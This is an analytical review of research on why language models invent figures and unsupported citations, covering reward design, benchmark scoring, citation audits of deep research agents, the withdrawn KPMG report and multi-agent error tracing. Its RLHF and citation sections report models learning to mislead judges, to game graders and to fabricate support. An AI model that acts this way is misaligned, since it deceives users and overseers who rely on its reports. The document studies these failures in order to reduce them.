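Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog. They found that the training software had cut each passage to about 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages were not enough to answer the questions. The reward models never received the passage, so they scored the argument using only the question and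 the two possible answers.

Under those conditions, the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That left persuasive argument as the main thing to reward. In the critics' own runs of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics then repeated the training with the full passage for both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But they didn't see rewards rise while accuracy fell, as in the original experiment, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of that pattern.

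Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the human ratings. They accept that optimising for feedback can encourage a model to mislead people, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. They object to presenting this experiment as a normal RLHF set-up. The original authors told them that the missing text was deliberate, since real raters have no time to read long articles. That fairly describes many raters, but the original paper never mentions the cuts.

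The corrected account may be more useful than the original for understanding unsupported numbers. A model had to support an answer without a source that contained it, and a judge that couldn't see the source decided the reward. Inventing statistics is a good strategy in that situation. When both the model and the judge had the source, being right became the better strategy. But accuracy here only means choosing the right one of two answers, so a model could be accurate and still invent a statistic in its argument. Neither team measured how often that happened.

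### Guessing under two scoring rules

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on careless raters. It compares a language model to a student taking an exam. Most exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If *p* is the probability that the student's best guess is right, guessing scores *p* on average and a blank scores zero. The student should therefore always guess, however small *p* is.

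The alternative is to subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
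|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |

(The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which must be a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above a confidence of two thirds.)

Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim. The researchers doubt that more hallucination tests would help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They want the established benchmarks to adopt penalties for wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold in each question, so that a model can adjust to it.

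The paper also discusses how errors first arise. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. This applies to facts recalled from memory, so it has little bearing on a model that has been given the relevant document.

### Objections to the scoring argument

The arithmetic is correct, and the researchers call the proof trivial, but it is still unclear how much of models' behaviour it explains. The researchers didn't train a model under either rule. A benchmark can encourage guessing only if developers train towards it or use its scores to choose between versions of a model. Developers can also reward abstention separately, however leaderboards score it. GPT-5.4, for example, rarely made up answers in Lewis's tests when its reasoning was switched on.

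A penalty also works only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. If a model assigns its guesses an 80% chance of being right when only 30% of them are, it will still answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 1.8 points per answer. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Reinforcement learning, which could teach a model when to abstain, can therefore also make the confidence estimates needed for that decision less accurate.

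The researchers concede that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are too simple for long answers. Their framework counts a biography as an error whether it contains one false statement or twenty.

### Does the argument apply to grounded answers?

Kalai and colleagues say that a system that searches and finds nothing useful still gains by guessing. This is true if the grader compares the answer with the facts, as in Joren and colleagues' study, where lucky guesses counted as successes.

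The result changes if the grader compares the answer with the documents. When the documents neither state nor imply a figure, they can't support any guess, so *p* is zero even if the guess happens to be true. Guessing and abstaining then both score zero under the ordinary exam rule, and any penalty for wrong answers makes guessing worse. Roig's benchmark goes further and gives the point for abstaining. The incentive to invent a number therefore comes from graders who don't check the answer against the documents, even if they check whether the number is true.

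Summaries involve a different choice, since a model can leave a figure out without mentioning that it is missing. Under an all-or-nothing rule like the one in FACTS Grounding, an optional figure can only lower the score. A marking scheme that gives points for covering revenue, growth and cash flow does the opposite, and encourages a model to fill all three places. (The template injection that Li and Liu found had the same result, but came from imitating examples and not from any reward.)

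### Do raters and reward models prefer invented detail?

Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive or long. The experiment closest to a direct test of made-up support concerns citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve models 900 questions about law, medicine and science without supplying any documents. The models were successive versions from three series. Each series began with a base model, trained only to continue text, and then went through fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences and a final stage.

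On questions whose real sources were obscure, the share of responses with a fabricated citation was 4.8% for the base models and 56.7% for the final versions. (The study also counts a real work cited for something it doesn't support.) Asking for citations had opposite effects on the two groups:

| | Question alone | With a request for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
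| Models after further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

In an analysis that followed the registered plan exactly, the last figure was 57.2% and the pattern was the same. Asking for citations also raised fabrication much more than asking for an equally long answer did, so length wasn't the main reason for the increase.

These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported, but other details fit it less well. Most of the rise came at the first stage, when the models learned to imitate example answers, and the rate then levelled off. If raters' preferences were the main cause, training on those preferences should have added more. Also, base models fabricate little partly because they seldom cite anything. One gave a citation in only 5% of its responses, compared with 76% for the final version in its series.

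Fabrication rose about as much on questions with obscure sources as on questions with famous ones. Naboulsi had predicted that it would rise most on questions with obscure sources, where a real citation exists but the model probably doesn't know it.

To see what a careless judge would reward, Naboulsi trained a preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the output of the further-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A judge who counts citations without checking them would therefore favour these models, but this doesn't show that the judges used in their training did so. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", since the models may have been following the instruction to cite. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

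In an experiment Naboulsi describes, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 tasks chosen because it could get high scores on them by cheating. The bad behaviour spread far beyond those tasks. In 27% of episodes, the model's reasoning showed signs of trying to please the grader. This is good evidence that a faulty reward can teach a general habit, but the researchers chose the faults deliberately, and the tasks had nothing to do with citations or figures.

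Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested a more ordinary reward. As one of several comparisons, they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to maximise the rating, from 0 to 10, that another model gave its answers for overall quality. The share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, it rose from 66.2% to 68.1%. On short factual questions, both models gave slightly fewer wrong answers than before training. In one example, correcting a factual error in a response raised its rating by only 0.1.

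So a reward for general quality can make long answers slightly less accurate. That effect covers claims of every kind, not just numbers, and the models were answering from memory. None of these experiments compares two answers that differ only in an invented figure, so the link from ratings to invented numbers is an inference. Someone could test it fairly cheaply by showing such pairs to raters and reward models, with and without the source.

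### Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to reverse the pressure to give complete and convincing answers. Their method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, gives an answer 1 point if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers took questions that real users had asked chatbots and kept those whose answers contained checkable facts. For each question, they saved up to ten web pages from a Google search, and they dropped questions with fewer than three pages. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each question without seeing the pages. For each answer, software selected the eight most relevant 512-token passages from the pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared the whole answer with them.

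The training algorithm, GRPO, then scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight answers earn 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two clean answers +1.73 and the other six −0.58. Training then makes answers like the two clean ones more likely and answers like the other six less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

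"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full point. In the exam analogy, a right answer and a blank both score 1, and a wrong answer scores 0. Answering then scores *p* on average and can never beat abstaining, so under this reward alone the model should abstain whenever its confidence is below 100%. A second term in the training objective prevents this by penalising the model for departing too far from its original behaviour. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers.

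The table compares Qwen3-8B before training with versions trained on three different rewards:

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Overall quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Share of supported claims (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
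| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

VeriScore nearly matched the binary reward on long answers but reduced chat quality much more. A model can raise its share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant statements or by keeping to generalities nobody would dispute. The binary reward gives no credit for padding, because an extra claim can only add a chance of failure.

After training, the model gave almost as much correct information as before. Its biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame, it abstained 55.2% of the time, but the share of questions it got right fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

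Its scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning stayed about the same or improved. Qwen3-4B's average over the ten skill tests fell slightly, from 58.7 to 58.2. Scores were stable partly because the researchers stopped training if any skill test fell by more than 10%. More than a third of the claims in the trained models' long answers were still false, as one would expect of small models writing from memory about obscure subjects.

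### Numbers that nothing contradicts

The checker's instructions list wrong dates, statistics and percentages as errors, but they also require full marks for an answer with information that is "NOT in the document, but DOES NOT contradict it". If no retrieved passage mentions a saving from the Leeds closure, an answer that invents one of $3.2 million earns the same reward as an answer that leaves it out. The method therefore discourages invented numbers only to the extent that a search is likely to find the real ones.

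Despite this gap, the training also sharply reduced unsupported claims. The test of long answers checked whether retrieved evidence supported each claim, which is stricter than checking whether anything contradicted it. A model probably can't predict which of its doubtful claims a web page will contradict, so it learns to drop doubtful claims in general. This should work best for subjects with plenty of coverage online. If a model writes mostly about the internal accounts of small companies, web pages would seldom contradict its doubtful claims, and it might learn to drop very few of them.

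The contradiction rule makes sense for answers from memory, because a search can easily miss the page that confirms a true statement, and a stricter rule would punish the model when the search fails. This reason doesn't apply when the user supplies all the documents and wants an answer from them alone, so the reward could require support for every number.

A good enough checker would be hard to find. It would have to accept valid calculations and reject real figures attached to the wrong thing. Even Claude Opus 5.5 accepted many misattributed figures in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' test. Training against a checker with this weakness could remove most of the purely invented figures but leave the misattributed ones, or even make them more common.

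### Rewards for cited reports

Developers have begun to include support from sources in the rewards for systems that search the web and write cited reports. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward made up of four scores:

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

The rubric lists what a good report on the question should contain, and a judge model marks each item from 0 to 4. The citation score measures how well the cited sources support the report's claims. Trained with this reward on 9,064 automatically built examples, the model roughly matched the best earlier open systems on three report-writing benchmarks, with about a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. This comparison covers overall quality and computing time, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced unsupported figures.

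With these weights, a reward that includes a check on sources can still favour an invented number. Suppose a report makes 20 well-supported claims and meets four of five equally weighted criteria. The fifth asks how much a policy saved, and the model hasn't found the answer. If it invents a figure and the judge accepts it, the rubric score rises by 0.2 and the total reward by 0.1. If the citation score is the share of claims that are supported, it falls from 20 out of 20 to 20 out of 21, which lowers the total reward by less than 0.01. On these assumptions, inventing the figure raises the expected reward if the judge accepts it more than about one time in ten.

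*DeepRubric* has a partial defence against this. Zhu, Wei and colleagues collect documents first and derive both the question and the factual criteria from them, whereas most systems ask a model to guess what a good report should contain. A second model then checks that the evidence supports each criterion. A wrong figure earns nothing if the criterion gives the correct saving, but if the criterion requires only that the report quantify the saving, a judge without the source cannot tell a real figure from an invented one. A reward designer could close this gap by putting the expected value in every numerical criterion and giving credit for stating that the figure could not be found.

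## Research reports with web citations: what the cited pages say

The page linked after a sentence doesn't always support that sentence. This problem is common in reports by deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a cited report. In a May 2026 test of leading models, nearly all the links worked and most led to pages on the right subject, but only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model, passed a check against the cited page. The test's scoring rules probably account for some of the failures.

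The studies in this area cover claims of every kind, and none gives a separate error rate for numbers. Several describe individual cases where the cited page gave a different figure or none.

### The 2023 audit of search engines

In an early audit in February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with links. Some queries were ordinary Google searches, and others were essay questions from an entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. People then checked whether the cited pages supported the answers.

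On average, 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision), and citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall). The engines differed widely:

| Search engine | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat often gave no citations, which pulled the average recall down. The other three engines averaged 65%.

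The annotators found YouChat's answers the most useful and Bing Chat's the least, the reverse of the order for precision. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between the two scores, based on only four engines. They think copying explains this inverse relationship. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, so its citations usually supported its statements, but the copied sentences didn't always answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

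Some of the queries called for a number that no page stated directly, such as how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child. The engines tended to answer these by stitching together related facts, such as her total number of awards. Liu and colleagues mention this because the answers read badly, and don't report how often the figures were wrong.

### Fourteen models and three tests

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC in the United States tested 14 newer models, using a language model as the judge. They connected each model to a web search tool, gave it research questions from two public benchmarks, and told it to write a report with links.

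A program then split each report into sentences and paired every sentence with its links. This step used fixed rules, so no language model could misread the report at that stage. The researchers fetched each linked page and applied three tests to each pair:

- *Does the link work?* The test fails if the page is missing, blocked or too slow to load.
- *Is the page relevant?* A judge model compares the sentence with up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether they are on the same topic.
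- *Does the page support the claim?* A judge model looks for the sentence's facts, numbers and dates in the page. The claim passes if they are "supported or consistent". It fails if the page contradicts them or lacks them, or if the judge is uncertain.

Onweller and colleagues call the third score "factual accuracy", but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim, so a true claim with the wrong link fails.

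| Model | Queries that produced a cited report | Links worked | Pages relevant | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
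| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

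For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of cited pages were relevant, but the models' median score for support was 54%. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links was broken, yet at least 46% of its citations led to a page on the right topic that failed the support test. A reader who only checks whether links open and look relevant will therefore miss most of the failures.

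Some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models, came second overall.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models which cite more also make more mistakes, because they have to combine material from more pages. GPT-5 Mini had the most cited passages (1,272) and the lowest support score of the 11 models. But the paper gives no comparable counts for the others, so readers can't check whether the pattern holds.

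The paper also appears to overstate the number of queries behind these scores. It reports 130, but several rates in the first column are impossible with 130 queries, and all of them are consistent with 30. If there were 30, Pixtral Large's scores are based on only five reports, and even the leading models' scores cover a fairly small set of topics.

### What counts as a failure

The program's rule for pairing sentences with links can lower the score. Suppose a report says, "Revenue rose 12%. Staff fell by 21. The Leeds office closed in March." The only link comes after the last sentence and leads to a news item about the closure. The program also pairs a link with any earlier sentences in the passage that have no link of their own, so it checks all three sentences against the news item. Only the third passes, and the passage scores 33%.

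Liu and colleagues count a citation only for the sentence that contains it. By their measures, the same passage has a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%. The support score in the newer study therefore mixes inaccurate citations with missing ones, and comparing it with the 74.5% from 2023 can't show whether citation accuracy has improved or declined.

The backward rule is reasonable for a writer who puts one link at the end of each paragraph, since many readers would assume the link covers the whole paragraph. It is less fair to a model that leaves background sentences uncited on purpose. Some of the differences between models may come from where they place their links.

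Citations are also hard to score when a sentence has several links. If two pages support a sentence only together, Liu and colleagues credit both citations. Onweller and colleagues test each page separately, so on a strict reading of their rule, both citations fail because neither page supports the whole sentence.

Page length may matter too. Onweller and colleagues give a limit of 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the relevance test, but don't say whether the support test had the same limit. If it did, a figure deep inside a long report would count as absent even if the model had copied it correctly. This would affect numbers in particular, since annual reports and statistical releases often put them in tables far below the introduction. It would also help explain why relevance scores were so much higher, because the opening of a page usually shows its topic.

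The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge model's verdicts by hand when they set it up, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. They also don't say how it treated figures that can be calculated from those on a page. A strict judge would fail these, while a lenient one could pass a figure that the page never mentions, because the instructions use the word "consistent".

Claude Opus 4.5 reached 77% under the same rules, so a low score isn't inevitable. The median failure rate of 46% is the share of claims that the judge didn't find in the pages the program had paired with them, which is not necessarily the share that the models made up.

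### More searching, less support

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited how much two of the models could search. They set a maximum number of tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a search engine, and raised it in steps from 2 to 150. Links worked and pages were relevant at least 92% of the time at every setting, but the share of supported claims fell:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
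|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The researchers report an average fall of about 42%, which is in percentage points. GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 points, or 79% of its starting score, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 22 points, or 28%.

GPT-5.4's score fell by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, by only 9 points between 10 and 100, and by another 20 points between 100 and 150. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell more evenly and changed little after 50 calls.

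The evidence for a decline is fairly good, because both models show it and Claude's scores fall at nearly every step. The size of the decline is much less certain, because the paper doesn't give the number of queries or claims behind each percentage, and those numbers could be very small. At two calls, GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 claims out of 14 and Claude's 80.0% could be 4 out of 5, although larger samples would fit as well. The 16.7% at 150 calls is so far below the neighbouring scores that the measurement needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

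GPT-5.4's result in the main test is also hard to reconcile with these figures. It scored 47.7% there, higher than at any setting above two calls in the search experiment. The leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls in the main test, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that count is per report. If it is, the search experiment's results imply a score of no more than about 37%.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. They think a model given many pages can still find the relevant ones but gets worse at tracking which page contains which fact. It would then attach real figures to the wrong source. However, in Lewis's tests, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on didn't fabricate more when the input was longer, though Lewis's documents were much tidier than the web and the answers were short.

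The scoring rules may also explain the lower score. A model that has read more pages can write more sentences that combine several of them, and these sentences score worse because each page is tested separately. More research may also produce longer paragraphs, with more uncited sentences before each link. Either change would lower the score even if the model were just as careful with each fact.

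Agents may also see less of each page when they collect more of them, because all the text has to fit into a limited space. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested the effect of seeing less, using a small model, Qwen3-4B, that wrote cited briefs on 63 research topics. The model saw between 400 and 1,500 characters of each source. The share of cited claims with support rose as it saw more:

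| Characters shown per source | Sources found by search | Sources known to be relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 37% |
| 800 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

The relevant sources were papers that human researchers had cited on the same topic. With 1,500 characters of text shown, having these sources did not change how well the claims were supported. A small checking model scored the claims, and a second checker from a different model family confirmed that support rose with the amount of text shown.

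A model that has seen only the opening of a paper may fill in details, including figures, from what such papers usually contain. Chaganti's result makes this a plausible cause of the decline in the search experiment but doesn't establish it, because Chaganti tested one small model and varied the amount of text per source, not the number of searches. Chaganti also notes that an earlier study, WebCiteS, found that models' citations got worse when they were shown full pages instead of selected extracts.

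A report with a lower share of supported claims can be just as useful as one with a higher share. If 40 of a report's 100 claims are supported, it has five times as many supported claims as a report with eight out of ten. But it also has 60 claims that the reader can't confirm from the links, compared with two in the shorter report, and nothing in the text shows which ones they are.

### Journalists' ratings of news answers

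For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists checked, among other things, whether each answer was accurate and whether its sources supported its claims.

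Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers, and significant accuracy problems appeared in 20%. The sourcing figure includes answers that gave no sources and answers that linked to pages that didn't contain the claim. It was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

Gemini was about as accurate as the other assistants, and every assistant had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers. Poor sourcing therefore wasn't a reliable sign of false content. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, so readers couldn't check claims that were often true. The wording of the questions may have made this worse. Each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and in response Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published.

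The 31% isn't comparable with Onweller and colleagues' failure rates, because it is a share of whole answers rather than of single citations. The journalists also judged for themselves which problems were significant, whereas the judge model failed any claim it couldn't confirm.

Two of the questions asked for a number. Of the answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. These ratings cover the whole answer, so the problem wasn't always the number. But the number of host countries was fixed, while the death toll had risen from one report to the next. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combined articles from different dates. If an answer presents the death toll from an early report as final, that claim is unsupported even though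 the figure is real.

ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports and cited two sources, but many of the numbers appeared in neither. SRF's journalist found it nearly impossible to find out whether they were true. Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that make an answer look researched but don't support its text. In one answer about the earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 links but referred to only three in the text.

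The BBC had run a smaller version of the study six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with any significant problem in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Some of the assistants had changed from paid to free versions in the meantime, so the comparison is approximate. The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how the assistants use their work. But they published many of the faulty answers alongside the sources, so outsiders can check them.

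### The KPMG report

Citations with similar faults have appeared in reports published by consulting firms. In October 2025, KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero checked the report's 45 citations in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and faulty citations, so it gains from finding such cases.

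Only five citations were accurate. Another 28 matched a real source but had the wrong title, author or other detail, and 12 were too vague to identify. The investigators compared the 33 identifiable sources with the claims they were cited for, and judged that 12 supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not.

Most of the unsupported claims were about what companies do with AI. For example, the report described AI agents at a Japanese railway company, but the cited press release dates from 2019 and doesn't mention AI. Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a republished Financial Times story, quotes several of the organisations. The bank UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways said the description of its services was "not accurate".

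GPTZero also questioned some of the numbers. The report's user figures for Doctolib, a medical booking service, seemed to date from 2022. The report also cited "KPMG research" for the claim that 55% of chief executives ranked AI "as their top investment priority". In KPMG's survey from the same month, 71% considered AI "a top investment priority", compared with 64% in the previous year's survey.

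GPTZero acknowledges that the difference may have an innocent explanation. The two percentages could be answers to different questions, since an executive can have several top priorities but only one first priority. The citation is too vague for a reader to check this.

KPMG removed the report from its websites in June 2026 while it investigated. Its spokesman said the firm expects staff to check AI-generated content, but didn't say whether AI had written any of the report. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool wrote some of it, because the titles were paraphrased so consistently and its own detector classified several passages as AI-written. This evidence is circumstantial, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed. The case shows that a major firm published unsupported claims with citations, but it can't be counted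 toward any particular model's error rate.

In addition to the KPMG case, GPTZero found fake footnotes in four reports from PwC's Middle East branch, according to the OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). PwC's American researchers wrote *Cited but Not Verified*.

By the time KPMG withdrew its report, trade publications had repeated the 55% figure, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT and Gemini were citing the report in their answers. If a chatbot now gives the figure and links to one of those articles, the claim would pass all three of Onweller and colleagues' tests, whether or not 55% of chief executives said so. The link will work, the page will be relevant and the page will contain the number.

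## Reports written by several agents: where the errors enter

Comparing a finished report with its links can reveal a failed citation, but not what caused it. Many deep research systems split the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions, and a figure may pass through three or four of them before it reaches the reader. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced failed citations in three open-source systems back to the agent responsible. In Nvidia's AI-Q, which had the most reliable citations of the three, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose at the last step, when the lead agent wrote the report. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were content that the agent's own input didn't support, and the rest were faults in the citations.

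The study counts sentences and gives no separate rate for numbers, although several of its examples are figures.

### From web page to report

The three systems share the same basic roles. A *searcher* shortens the pages that a search engine finds, either by extracting snippets or by writing a summary. A *researcher* combines this material into a note with citations. An *orchestrator* assigns the work and turns the notes into the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, which drafts an outline. In MS-Agent, a *reporter* writes the report one chapter at a time, and the orchestrator then edits it. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator never runs a search itself and receives only its researchers' answers and short digests of single pages.

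Each handover saves space, and each is a chance for a figure to change or lose its source. Suppose a company's filing (source A) says that closing the Leeds office "should save up to $3.2 million over four years", and a news item (source B) reports that the office closed in March. The figure might travel like this:

| Agent | Text | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | "should save up to $3.2 million over four years" | A |
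| Researcher | "The Leeds office closed in March, saving $3.2 million a year." | B |
| Orchestrator | "Closing the Leeds office cut annual costs by $3.2 million." | B |

The filing implies an average saving of at most $0.8 million a year, so the report overstates the saving at least fourfold. The linked page is about the closure and contains no figure. The researcher made the mistake, and the orchestrator restated the researcher's note correctly and kept the citation.

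NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes an automatic check in AI-Q that compares the report's citations with the pages the system retrieved. This check should catch an invented link, but the link to source B would pass because the system retrieved the news item.

### Testing one agent at a time

Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with the text that agent received, and not with the original web pages. An agent is therefore answerable only for its own changes. For each sentence that needs a citation, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) works through three questions in order:

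1. *Does the agent's input support the sentence?* The judge copies out the supporting passages, and software confirms that they appear word for word in the input. If the passages together don't fully support the sentence, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. *Did those passages have citations?* The judge sets aside any that didn't. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
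3. *Does the sentence have the right citations?* If it has none, the error is an *uncited output*. If it has some, the judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these aren't enough to support it, the error is *insufficient citations*.

To see the four types side by side, suppose that the researcher had copied the saving correctly and cited source A. Suppose also that the planner's outline, which has no citations, mentions 389 staff. The orchestrator could then make any of these errors:

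| Orchestrator's sentence | Cites | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "The closure should save $3.2 million a year." | A | hallucination |
| "The company has 389 staff." | A | uncited input reliance |
| "The closure should save up to $3.2 million over four years." | nothing | uncited output |
| "The closure should save up to $3.2 million over four years." | B | insufficient citations |

The first sentence contains an unsupported number. The second may contain one, since nothing shows where the planner got the 389. The last two give the right figure, but a reader can't confirm it from the citation.

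To check the judge, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q in the same way, and the judge's labels matched theirs 76% of the time. That is good enough to tell a very reliable agent from a very unreliable one, but small differences between agents mean little. Nobody checked the judge on the other two systems.

The test is also weak on numbers. It leaves out tables, where reports often put most of their figures. The instructions for the first question require support for every factual claim, but the other support checks count a sentence as fully supported if "most information" in it is supported. This looser standard is also used to identify failed sentences in the final report, so a long sentence with one wrong figure could be missed entirely.

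### Which agents made errors

The researchers ran each system on 20 research questions and tested between 110 and 200 sentences or snippets for most agents. The table shows the share with an error of any type:

| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summary of one document | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several documents | 62.0% | none | none |
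| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

("None" means that the system has no such step.)

Agents that worked on one document at a time did far better than those that combined several. This is partly because text taken from a single page has only one possible source, which leaves fewer ways to fail. But combining documents also seems to produce more false content. Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors by AI-Q's researcher agent and 92% of those by MS-Agent's.

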